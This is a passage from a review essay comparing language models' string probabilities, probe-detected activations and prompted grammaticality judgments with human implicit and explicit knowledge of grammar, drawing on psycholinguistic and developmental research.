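Removing connections between features gave a more consistent result. The copies did worse on concrete words in all but a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Training had given those connections a special role, even though the network was designed to leave little room for one.

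Researchers still disagree about how far this extends. In one classic pair of patients, a man read nonsense words perfectly but only 47% of irregular words, while the other patient read 90% of real words but not even the simplest nonsense words. Bullinaria thinks a single-route network can reproduce only the first deficit. Sibley and Kello, in *Surface and Phonological Dyslexia*, report two networks that mimic both deficits without separate parts for whole words and smaller units. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general guide to the structure of the mind, and that each case needs to be judged on its own evidence.

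Gemma 4 31B meets the same standard as CAV and PW. Its base version did better than its tuned version when measured by string probability, and worse when prompted. Tuning could not have produced both differences just by raising or lowering a single quantity of grammatical knowledge. But explaining them doesn't require two stores of knowledge either, because tuning may have changed what kind of text the model assigns high probability to, as White and Arase suggest, without altering its grammar.

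### One brain, one set of parameters

The objection that both measurements come from one network would apply equally to people. Each of Ellis's learners took all five tests with the same brain, and nobody treats that as evidence that the tests measured the same knowledge. Even psychologists who think a single memory system could explain the results from amnesia base their case on simulations and test scores, not on the fact that the brain is one connected organ.

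Brains have regions that differ in structure, and an injury can destroy one while sparing another. In most language models, every parameter takes part in computing every token, but they need not all matter equally, as the two routes in Plaut and Shallice's network show. Finding out whether a language model has a comparable division of labour for judging sentences requires experiments on its internal workings.

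A single network can even learn the same subject in two ways. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes how Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network memorised answers from its training examples and also developed a general method. For a time the memorised answers interfered with the general method, and the network did badly on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. The same parameters therefore held two different kinds of knowledge, though neither was explicit in the human sense, since the network could not state what it had learned.

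The objection therefore leaves open whether a language model has more than one kind of linguistic knowledge, but it shifts the burden of proof. With people, differences in how they learned a language and the effects of brain damage give some reason to suspect two systems before anyone compares their judgments with their speech. A model has one set of parameters, and its answers can differ from its string probabilities simply because the contexts differ. Anyone who claims that the answers express a second kind of knowledge needs evidence of how the model produces them, beyond the fact that they differ from the probabilities.

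## Are token probabilities a model's implicit knowledge of grammar?

The comparison also treats string probabilities as a model's implicit knowledge of grammar, and that assumption needs checking too. A sentence's probability depends not only on its grammar but also on its length, rare words, topic and the plausibility of its message, and these other influences can outweigh the grammar.

Hu and colleagues, in their theory of string probability and grammaticality, report that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first string is ungrammatical, but people usually write about only one moon. In 1957 Chomsky illustrated the difference between probability and grammaticality with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was very improbable when he wrote it but which English speakers still recognise as grammatical. Katzir goes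 further and calls the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. If he is right, string probabilities may show some implicit knowledge, but not knowledge of grammar as such.

### How message and grammar produce a string

Hu and colleagues start with how a sentence gets into the text that a model learns from. A writer has a message m in mind and either words it according to the grammar (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is a sum over all possible messages and both outcomes:

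P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here P(m) is the probability of the message, P(g | m) is the probability that the writer words it correctly or incorrectly, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume each message has exactly one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages.

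They also assume that errors are rare. Let ε be the probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make at that point. A grammatical string gets nearly all its probability from its own message, so P(s) ≈ P(m). An ungrammatical string s′ can only arise by mistake, mainly from messages whose correct wording is one error away. If m is the only such message, then:

P(s′) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m)

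Dividing the grammatical sentence's probability by that of its faulty counterpart cancels P(m) and leaves K / ε. Suppose, as an invented example, that writers make an error in one sentence in 100 (ε = 0.01) and could make any of 20 errors (K = 20). The grammatical sentence is then 2,000 times as probable as the faulty one, whether the message is common or rare. This justifies comparing minimal pairs.

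The comparison fails when the sentences' messages don't match. If a grammatical sentence's message has a probability of 10⁻¹² and a faulty sentence's message has a probability of 10⁻⁸, then with the same error rate, the faulty sentence has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², five times that of the grammatical one. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model could give the second a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia", which would not show that the model had failed to learn how reflexive pronouns work.

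Even in a minimal pair, the probability of the message may not cancel completely. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is one error away from both "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The key to the cabinet is on the table", so both messages add to its probability. If people mentioned a single key three times as often as several, the faulty string would be four times as probable as the plural message alone would make it, and the advantage of "are" would fall from 2,000 to 500. Hu and colleagues assume that this extra contribution, relative to the intended message, is about the same for every pair. That is a reasonable simplification when averaging over thousands of pairs, but it could mislead a researcher studying only one.

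### Testing the framework

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two base models for each language, ranging from 102 million to 70 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues predicted that the log probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a minimal pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. The correlation was strong in both languages. It generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, which they estimated with a separate model that represents sentences as points in space and places similar ones close together. These results confirm that the message affects the probabilities, but they are not evidence that the models know grammar, because a model with no grammar would also give the two sentences similar probabilities and show a strong correlation.

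The comparison with human ratings is a better test of grammar. If the effect of the message cancels within each pair, pairs with larger differences in log probability should also have larger differences in human acceptability ratings. Hu and colleagues took English pairs from articles in a linguistics journal and Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. They discarded the most dissimilar pairs, such as a good sentence about falling apples matched with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Differences in probability correlated with differences in human ratings in both languages. The framework also implies that this correlation should weaken as the sentences in a pair become less similar in meaning. It did in English, but not clearly in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied less in how well they matched, or that the model measuring similarity of meaning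 was worse in Chinese.

Their third prediction was that string probability might do a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are not in pairs. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On English sentences pooled from five datasets, neither model exceeded 0.75, even when Hu and colleagues adjusted the scores for sentence length and word frequency. The same models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs.

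Sentence length alone rules out a perfect probability cut-off. English has no longest sentence, so for any faulty string there are infinitely many grammatical sentences that are less probable. This explains why critics in the *PNAS* exchange could not find a cut-off that worked, even if the models do have grammatical knowledge. Poor separation isn't evidence that they have it, since a model without it would do no better. The evidence is their accuracy on pairs and their match with human ratings.

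Language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, yet the probabilities they assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap a great deal. Hu and colleagues leave open why this happens, but their framework suggests an answer. Each sentence generated from the model has a probability ε of containing an error, whatever its topic. If ε is one in 100, about 99% of the sentences would be grammatical, but a particular ungrammatical string about a common topic could still be more probable than a particular grammatical sentence about a rare one.

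### Other kinds of oddity

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compares grammatical errors with other ways of making a sentence strange. The researchers wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and made four variants of each. In this example, they replaced "cold water" with "cold beer" (fine but less frequent), "cold tears" (odd but possible), "cold laptops" (senseless) or "water cold" (ungrammatical).

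If string probability mainly measured grammar, "water cold" should have lowered it most. All three kinds of strange ending lowered it more than "cold beer" did in each of the eight models, but senseless endings like "cold laptops" lowered it more than ungrammatical ones in every model. Odd endings like "cold tears" lowered it about as much as ungrammatical ones in seven models and more in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare judging grammar by probability to judging the salt in a dish by a diner's face, since too much salt and too much oregano both produce a grimace.

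These results are compatible with the framework of Hu and colleagues. "A glass of cold laptops" is a different and far less probable message than "a glass of cold water", whereas "water cold" is most likely the same message with a word-order error. Both sides accept that a low probability does not show that a sentence is ungrammatical, but they disagree about whether comparing minimal pairs is enough to credit a model with knowing the difference.

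Leivada and colleagues have the stronger argument about the comparison with people. A minimal pair shows that grammar affects a model's probabilities when a researcher keeps nearly everything else the same. Native speakers don't need that control, because they can usually tell that "a glass of cold laptops" is nonsense and "a glass of water cold" is badly worded. A single probability combines the two problems, so it can't be the counterpart of a native speaker's sense of grammar. The study tested only reversed word order, and other errors might rank differently against nonsense, but a single probability still wouldn't separate bad grammar from nonsense.

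### Grammar in a model's activations

A model computes its probabilities from thousands of internal activations, which may represent grammar and message separately even though the final probability combines them. Two studies from 2026 used probes to look for grammar in these activations.

For *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, the researchers made damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the last token, usually a full stop. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do little computation itself. They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or collected, which contain much subtler errors.

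In six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probes chose the right sentence in 80% to 88% of the BLiMP pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for string probability. The probes also did better on CoLA, a collection of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for string probability. The table gives the range across the six models for some of the BLiMP categories.

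| What the pair tests | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 79–88% | 88–97% |
| Words such as "ever" that need a suitable context | 67–72% | 80–91% |
| Which objects and other phrases a verb allows | 65–73% | 79–85% |
| Agreement of "himself", "themselves" and similar words | 98–99% | 90–98% |
| Sentences that leave out repeated words | 82–89% | 71–78% |

To check whether the probes had only learned to detect unlikely sentences, the researchers also tested them on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probes did substantially worse than string probability on these pairs. Probe scores and string probabilities were also only weakly correlated on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31).

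*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* covers 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and uses an even simpler probe. It takes the average activations for grammatical sentences, μ₁, and for ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and subtracts one from the other:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if θ · x is positive, where x is the sentence's activations with the mean activation subtracted. The researchers fitted this probe on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 BLiMP patterns. They counted it as successful on a pattern only if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13% of the patterns in the smallest model and 94% in the largest.

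Several controls make it unlikely that these probes depend on something other than grammar. Probes fitted on the word just before an error, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump", found essentially nothing, while those fitted on the error itself often succeeded. The researchers also fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned to detect probability would then have classified ordinary sentences the wrong way round, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Probes fitted on plausible sentences lost only about one point when tested on implausible ones.

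Probes fitted on grammar also picked up differences in plausibility or truth in about 11% of the combinations tested, compared with 56% when researchers tested them across grammatical patterns. Subtracting the component that the probes shared with these other properties made little difference to how well the probes detected errors.

The two studies differ on whether probes are more accurate than string probabilities. With the simpler probe, string probability was up to 13 percentage points more accurate on minimal pairs in some models, mostly small ones, while the probe was up to 7 points more accurate in others, mostly large. Researchers trained this probe on only 1,600 sentences and used only the final layer. In the other study, they used much more training data and chose the layer where the probe worked best. A probe's score therefore depends partly on how well researchers built it, and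 a better probe could score higher without any change in the model's knowledge.

### Transfer to other languages

A probe that had learned only the quirks of English test sentences should fail in other languages. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, probes trained on English matched or outperformed string probability on unpaired sentences in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probe's AUC was 0.83 for Swedish and 0.67 for Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for string probability. But string probability did better than the probes on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested.

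Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. The researchers suggest that models represent grammar mainly in terms of English, which dominates their training data. But they tested these probes only in a 1-billion-parameter model. They also trained them on existing test sets instead of deliberately damaged text, which may have contributed to the poor transfer.

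In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, how well probes fitted on English transferred to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese also varied by model. Compared with probes fitted on the language itself, their success rate fell only slightly in the Llama models but sharply in one OLMo and one Qwen model. Some models therefore seem to represent errors in different languages similarly. But even when fitted and tested on the same language, successful probes in the five strongest models averaged only about 67% accuracy in English and about 61% in the other languages.

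These results count against Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is foreign to language models. At least some models represent the two differently enough for a simple calculation to separate them.

### Information that a model may not use

A probe shows that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to know how old she is. Similarly, activations could differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a by-product of other computations, without affecting which word the model predicts next.

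Li and Kim, who studied 25 models, acknowledge that grammatical information in the activations need not reach the output probabilities, and they leave the search for causal links to future work. To establish such a link, researchers would have to change the activations along the direction θ and see whether the model's next words or answers also change. If shifting the activations towards "ungrammatical" made "is" more probable after "The keys to the cabinet", that would be evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. If the shift changed only the model's answers to questions about sentences, the information would look more like a basis for judgment.

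Implicit linguistic knowledge has to show in use, so information that never affects what a model writes or answers would not count, however accurately a probe can recover it. A direction in the activations that marks errors might also come partly from explicit instruction. Li and Kim point out that pretraining text may include language lessons and papers about grammaticality, including the paper that introduced BLiMP. They suggest repeating the experiments with models trained on text that controls for such material.

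### Three measurements and two places

Researchers can measure a model's grammar through its probabilities, its activations or its answers, but the human comparison has only two categories, implicit and explicit knowledge. The usual mapping treats probabilities as implicit knowledge and answers as explicit knowledge, which leaves out activations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses "implicit" in its title to refer to activations.

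Whether activations or probabilities count as a model's implicit knowledge can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model's activations correctly mark an agreement error, but the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong verb. If activations count, the model has implicit knowledge of agreement and fails to apply it, whereas if probabilities count, it lacks that knowledge.

A defender of the comparison can reply that there need not be as many kinds of knowledge as measurements. Ellis gave his learners five tests and sorted the tests into two groups by how their scores varied together. Researchers could do the same with models by checking which measurements tend to be wrong about the same sentences. Part of the evidence already exists, since probe scores correlate weakly with probabilities, and Song and colleagues found only modest agreement between probabilities and answers.

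The researchers who trained probes on damaged text also asked the same six base models for yes/no judgments, after showing them a few worked examples. The probes were more accurate than the answers in every model and on every dataset, and the two smallest models answered BLiMP questions at close to chance. But accuracy alone does not show whether a model's answers tend to go wrong on the same sentences as its probe or on the same sentences as its probabilities, and that comparison is missing. If answers and probes agreed closely while probabilities differed from both, the main division would not match the usual mapping of implicit and explicit knowledge. The models tested were also base models with at most 9 billion parameters, whose answers are probably weaker than those of the larger models on which prompting now works well.

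### Why keep probabilities as the implicit side?

Token probabilities are the strongest candidate for a model's implicit knowledge of grammar because the model generates text from them. It writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because "are" had a high enough probability, regardless of what a probe could have found in its activations. Probabilities therefore meet the requirement that implicit knowledge show in use. They also don't depend on a classifier that researchers have trained on their own grammaticality labels.

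Hu and colleagues apply Firestone's argument for fair tests here because developers train language models to give high probability to real text. They borrow an example from Andrew Lampinen, who says nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube.

Topic and plausibility affect human speech too, which weakens the objection that they influence string probability. People seldom say "The moons emerge" either, and linguists don't conclude that they are unsure of the plural. Researchers infer a speaker's implicit grammar from contrasts in what the person says and accepts, and they can infer a model's from differences in probability within minimal pairs. On this view, string probability is evidence of implicit knowledge in the way that speech is, and no single probability has to determine whether a sentence is grammatical.

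This defence holds only when the researcher measures probabilities in a setting like the one in which the model writes. Instruction-tuned models mostly write replies to requests, so an isolated sentence may not meet this condition, as Gemma 4 31B's results suggested. Pasternak's emphasis marks raise a similar problem, since models rarely produce them unprompted. To measure implicit knowledge with such sentences, a researcher would need to compare probabilities inside a reply the model might plausibly write.

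## Does a model have a separate ability for judging sentences?

People can speak a language fluently for decades without becoming good at judging or describing it. In *Measuring children's metalinguistic awareness*, Roehr-Brackin cites research by Kurvers and colleagues, who found that adults who could not read or write could identify rhymes but, like pre-school children, often could not treat language as something to think about. Judging sentences therefore seems to require more than growing up and speaking every day.

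Whether a model's prompted judgments count as explicit knowledge depends partly on whether the model has a separate ability for making them. That ability could be a separate body of knowledge about language, or a separate way of applying the knowledge it uses to write. Psychologists who study children have defended both possibilities.

### Analysis and control

*Factors in the Growth of Linguistic Awareness* (Bialystok, 1986) divides metalinguistic ability into the analysis of linguistic knowledge and the control of linguistic processing. Analysis concerns how structured the knowledge is. In an example that Roehr-Brackin takes from Bialystok's later work, a child first associates "dog" with "bone" through their meanings, then associates "dog" with "cat" because both are animals, and eventually groups all three words because they are nouns. Control is the ability to attend to one aspect of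 a sentence, such as its form, and ignore the rest.

On this account, judging sentences relies on analysis and control, two skills that all language use requires to some degree, rather than on a separate faculty. Conversation demands little of either, reading and writing demand a moderate amount, and metalinguistic tasks demand a lot. Children become able to judge sentences as they get better at both skills.

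In 1988 Bialystok tested the two components, analysis and control, with different kinds of odd sentence. A child needs analysis to notice the error of form in "Apples on trees grow", which has a sensible message, and control to ignore the silly message of "Apples grow on noses" and accept its grammar. If the components are distinct, some experiences, perhaps including growing up bilingual, should affect one more than the other. In her 2001 review, *Metalinguistic aspects of bilingual processing*, Bialystok found a reliable bilingual advantage on tasks that demand a lot of control but not on those that demand a lot of analysis. The separation is not complete, however. In the studies summarised in ACTFL's *Bilingualism and Metalinguistic Skills*, she had predicted that fully bilingual children would do better than partially bilingual ones on analysis too, and the results largely agreed.

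Roehr-Brackin doubts that experiments can separate ignoring a sentence's meaning from attending to its form. To judge the form of "Apples grow on noses", a child has to ignore its meaning, and in doing so is already attending to its form.

The sentence about noses is still a useful test for a model, because a prompted judgment could separate the sentence's grammar from its meaning, which a single string probability cannot do. Probes can separate the two in the activations of some small base models, but the smallest of these models answer questions about grammar at close to chance. In Bialystok's terms, they seem to have analysis without control. They may also simply have failed to understand the question, a familiar problem when testing five-year-olds.

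### Redescribing what one already knows

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children first master a procedure and then recode the knowledge in it so that other mental processes can use it. She called this representational redescription. Abrahamsen (1993) summarises its levels in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*. At level I the knowledge is implicit, and the child can carry out the procedure but can't break it into parts. At level E1 other mental processes can use those parts, and at level E+ the child is also conscious of them and can put them into words.

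Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a man that does not exist. A child at level I can only draw the usual man. Later the child can leave out a leg, and later still swap an arm and a leg. In several areas she studied, children were at level I at age three or four, E1 at about five, and E+ at six or seven, though they may pass through the levels earlier in language.

McClelland (2021) retells one of Karmiloff-Smith's French examples in *Representational Redescription*. "Un mouchoir" means both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief", and young children use it correctly. A child may then start saying the incorrect "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", apparently to keep the two meanings apart. Later the child drops the "de" and sounds the same as at the beginning. Karmiloff-Smith held that the knowledge behind the phrase had changed by then. If she was right, an observer can't tell from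 correct use alone which kind of knowledge produced it, and the mistake is more informative than the correct phrases before and after it.

She also held that success sets off redescription. The child who starts saying "un de mouchoir" had no error to correct.

### The 1993 argument about neural networks

Learning that begins with success was a problem for the neural networks of the time, because a network learns by changing its connections to reduce its errors and stops changing once the errors are gone. McClelland had built a network that judged which side of a balance would go down. Like children, it first relied on the number of weights on each side and later also used their distance from the middle. When he presented it at Oxford in 1987, Karmiloff-Smith told him that he had dealt with implicit knowledge but left out redescription, which mattered more to her.

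Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, made this a general argument. A network stores what it learns about a subject in one mesh of connections. According to the passages quoted in Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, this has advantages but makes it practically impossible to use one dimension of the knowledge independently of the others. The knowledge is "in the system" but not yet "to the system". Applied to grammar, the argument would be that a network can choose the right verb without having the rule in any form that another process could use.

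They also suggested a remedy based on an existing method for removing the least relevant units from a trained network. The system could keep the original network for everyday use and prune a copy, which might be simple enough for other processes to work on.

Abrahamsen liked the idea of the pruned copy but was not convinced that children need new representations at all. She imagined a girl, Paloma, who has concepts of heads, arms and legs and has drawn so many people that she does it automatically. To leave out a leg, Paloma only needs a new process that uses her concept of a leg to find the matching step in the drawing procedure. Abrahamsen admitted that such a general process should improve every skill at once, while Karmiloff-Smith's children progressed one area at a time. But she pointed out that the ages were rather similar across areas.

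Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the capacity for redescription came first and that human language was one of its products, but Dennett suggested that redescription depends on learning a language. A child who has heard "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may repeat the words near the stove with little idea of what they mean. The words gradually become labels that the child can call up and examine even away from the stove. Dennett compares them to check marks that someone makes on shoeboxes while searching thousands of them for a key. A mark replaces a hard task with an easy one, as long as nobody could mistake it for an accidental smudge.

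Almost thirty years later, McClelland accepted that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He described work with Andrew Lampinen that partly changes this. In their system, a pattern of activity sets the connection strengths of a second network, so the pattern acts as a description of how to play a game. Another network learned to turn the pattern for winning into the pattern for losing, and could then do so for games it had not practised on. McClelland acknowledged that Lampinen set this process up from outside, whereas children redescribe their knowledge unprompted.

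The replies suggest two ways in which a language model might judge sentences without a separate faculty. If Abrahamsen is right, a question could lead a model to judge sentences with the same knowledge it uses to write them. If Dennett is right, a model has a supply of labels from the start, because it learns from text full of words such as "noun" and "ungrammatical". A language model also has an advantage over the networks of 1993, because it can write down a rule and then use it as input.

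### Where a model's judgments come from

Developers do not give language models a separate component for judging sentences. A recipe and a question about grammatical agreement pass through the same layers. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the choice of parameters is learned during training.

The model has to learn to judge sentences from text, such as grammar books, dictionaries and learners' forums, where sentences appear alongside comments on them. In *Speaking of Language*, a selective overview of research on metalanguage (language about language), Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) count even a request for a limerick about cheese as metalinguistic, because it refers to a kind of text. By that definition, instruction tuning uses a lot of metalanguage, though little of it concerns grammar. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B did almost as well as the tuned version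 on White and Arase's grammar questions, so pretraining alone can provide most of the skill.

A model that has learned how people use a word may not be able to describe that use. Schneider and Anastasopoulos discuss an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". One of the judges suggested that language models could help with such questions because they learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing. Schneider and Anastasopoulos object that he overlooked the difference between learning patterns of usage and being able to state them when prompted.

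In an experiment by Behzad and colleagues, models had to choose between an original sentence and a corrected one. The question could be in a different language from the sentences, and the models' choices depended heavily on the language of the question. A person who barely knew that language would have trouble too. Still, if models had a single ability to judge sentences that worked the same way however the question was asked, one would not expect its language to matter so much.

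It is unknown how much of the skill comes from text about language, and Schneider and Anastasopoulos list this among their open questions. The filtered training data that Li and Kim proposed for their work on probes would help answer it.

### Drawing trees and finding rules

Some researchers reserve "metalinguistic ability" for the kind of analysis that linguists do. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes test this ability in *Large linguistic models* (2023), and in 2025 they reported results for four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview. The last, an OpenAI model from September 2024, works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Each task had 30 items, all newly written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each answer, and the majority decided the mark.

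"Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted her plaster cast removed or that she wanted another woman expelled. All four models called the sentence ambiguous, but only o1-preview drew two trees that captured the difference. Another task used sentences such as "When do you think she will arrive?", in which linguists treat "when" as having moved from the end to the front. The models had to mark its original position in a tree. The table shows how often they succeeded.

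| Task | o1-preview | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a sentence is recursive (has a phrase inside another of the same type) | 90% | 100% |
| Draw a tree of a recursive sentence | 87% | About 36% |
| Draw trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a tree that shows movement | 93% | 20–27% |
| State where a sound rule applies | 63% | Below 14% |

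The first row means little because all 30 sentences were recursive, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get full marks. o1-preview's three misses therefore do not show that it was a worse judge. The trees are better evidence, since a model cannot produce a correct tree just by favouring one answer. On ambiguity, o1-preview did significantly better than the average of the other three models (p = 0.007), but its lead over each of them separately was not significant after Beguš and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. On movement, its lead over each one was clear.

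In the last task, the models were given 40 words from each of 30 small languages invented for the test. In one language, consonants such as "f" and "s" were doubled between vowels, as in "affo" and "amessi". The o1-preview model stated this rule correctly. Llama 3.1 gave a rule that doubled them before any vowel, although the list included "hao", which has a single "h" before a vowel. Reber's subjects could not report the rules of their grammar, but they had studied their strings earlier, while the models could refer to all 40 words as they answered.

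A model can judge sentences well without being able to analyse them. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked GPT-4 to rate pairs such as "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" and "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", and reports a perfect score on the English items. Linguists explain how such questions are formed by movement, but when Beguš and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw movement trees, it got only 20% right. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, and the models had to write their trees as typesetting code, which adds its own difficulty. Still, people also recognise errors they cannot explain, so defenders of the comparison can fairly cite this resemblance as support.

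It is less clear that these analyses involve redescription, which has to start from the system's own working knowledge. Beguš and colleagues accept that the training text must have included examples of linguistic analysis, so o1-preview could have learned to draw trees from textbooks, as a student does. It could not have read the rules of the invented languages, but it had never used those languages either, so it had no procedure to redescribe. A better test would use a rule that a model follows in its own writing but that its training data never describes. If the model could state that rule without seeing examples of it, it would have redescribed knowledge it already used.

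### Reasoning before answering

Beguš and colleagues speculate that o1-preview did better because it reasons in steps. They did not test it with the reasoning switched off, and it may well differ from the other models in ways besides reasoning, so their results cannot show how much the reasoning contributed.

Reasoning of this kind looks like the deliberate use of a rule. Someone who deliberately checks "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" will find the subject, recall that the verb has to agree with it, and notice that "is" does not. A model can write the same steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. In Ellis's terms, this would be controlled access to knowledge that the model can verbalise. It is a much better candidate for explicit knowledge than the probability the model assigns to "Yes" straight after a question.

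However, the written steps may not determine the answer. People sometimes decide by feel and supply the rule afterwards, and a model's text could be similarly misleading. Researchers could check by changing the line that identifies "keys" as the subject so that it names "cabinet" instead. If the model then accepted "is", its answer would depend on the written steps. If it still rejected "is", something else would be producing the judgment.

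The evidence is mixed on whether models can apply rules they are given. Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe work in which researchers put a dictionary and a grammar book for a little-documented language into the prompt and asked for translations. In their own group's tests on 16 languages, this method produced almost usable translations into English from languages such as Kalamang and Chuvash. Later studies questioned whether the models had understood and used the grammar. This doubt is reasonable because grammar books usually contain translated examples as well as rules, and a model could rely on the examples and the dictionary instead.

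It is also uncertain whether reasoning improves simple judgments. Hu and Levy noted that a model's errors can disappear when it reasons first, but Beguš and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that reasoning can worsen performance on some tasks, and grammar could be one of them. The German learners whom Green and Hecht tested corrected far more sentences than they could explain, and a model that reasoned from a crude rule might likewise override a correct preference. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same minimal pairs with and without reasoning, and including as many bad sentences as good ones.

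### Design, training and learned specialisation

Developers don't design models with a separate faculty for judging sentences, but this doesn't set models apart from people as sharply as it seems to. Research on adults who could not read suggests that people acquire much of this ability through schooling and literacy, so it may not be a built-in faculty for them either.

Models and human learners differ more in their training, because pretraining has no equivalent of a learner's separate grammar lessons. But a single training procedure can still produce specialised parts, as it did in Plaut and Shallice's reading network.

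Researchers could test whether a model has a separate ability for judging sentences by disabling parts of the model and measuring its string probabilities and its prompted judgments on the same minimal pairs. Suppose that disabling one part ruined the model's answers about agreement, but "are" remained more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the model could still answer questions on other subjects, that would be good evidence of a specialised ability to judge sentences. Without this last check, the model might only need that part to understand questions of any kind. If all damage that harmed the judgments harmed the probabilities equally, the model would seem to judge sentences with the same grammar it uses to assign probabilities.

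The probe studies did not test whether a model's internal representations reflect the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A model needs this distinction to judge a sentence instead of responding to its message. Schneider and Anastasopoulos raise the question but cite no study that answers it, though they do not claim to cover the whole field. Without such evidence, it is unclear whether training gives models a separate ability to judge sentences.

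## Does a model consult its own probabilities when it judges a sentence?

Linguists ask native speakers whether a sentence is acceptable because they assume the answer comes, directly or indirectly, from the speaker's own grammar. But a correct answer can also come from other knowledge. A British speaker who never says "gotten" can correctly report that Americans accept it, but that report isn't evidence of how the speaker talks.

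A model might correctly reject "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" because it would itself write "are", or because it has learned from its training text what English speakers accept. In the first case, researchers could use prompts to study the grammar a model writes with, as linguists use a speaker's judgments to study the speaker's grammar. In the second, prompts would only show how much the model has learned about English.

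### Why compare a model with its near-twins?

The obvious test is to check whether a model's answers match its own string probabilities. But if both measurements are accurate, they will match to some extent anyway, because both follow the rules of English. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and also with those of other models. For each minimal pair, let D be the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences, and let J be the strength of the model's preference when prompted, counterbalanced for order. If model A consults its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict model B's:

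r(J_A, D_A) > r(J_A, D_B)

Here r is the correlation across all the pairs.

This inequality could also hold for a less interesting reason. If A is a Llama model and B is a Qwen model, they were trained on different text and behave differently. A's answers, like anything else it computes, will then tend to resemble A's other output more than B's. The inequality would be much more convincing evidence if it held when B was almost identical to A.

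Models that differ only in their random seed come closest to this. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters or the order of the text. Two models with the same design and training text but different seeds should learn nearly the same things, but their parameters differ and their probabilities differ slightly. If model A's answers predicted A's probabilities better than they predicted the other model's, the answers would have to contain information specific to A. The study used versions of OLMo-2, with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, that its developers had trained on the same data in different orders.

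Song and colleagues sorted the other comparisons by how closely the models were related: the base and tuned versions of one model, models from the same family, and unrelated models. They also measured similarity directly, without prompts, by correlating D_A with D_B.

### Accurate answers with no advantage for self

The 21 open models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. None had extra training for the task. The grammar test used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP and 378 based on examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Some of the prompts asked which sentence was grammatical or acceptable. Others directly asked the model to introspect, with the question "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?"

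All the models did better than chance by both methods. String probabilities were more accurate than prompts in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and less accurate in the rest. Misunderstanding the question therefore cannot fully explain the low agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25) between the two methods.

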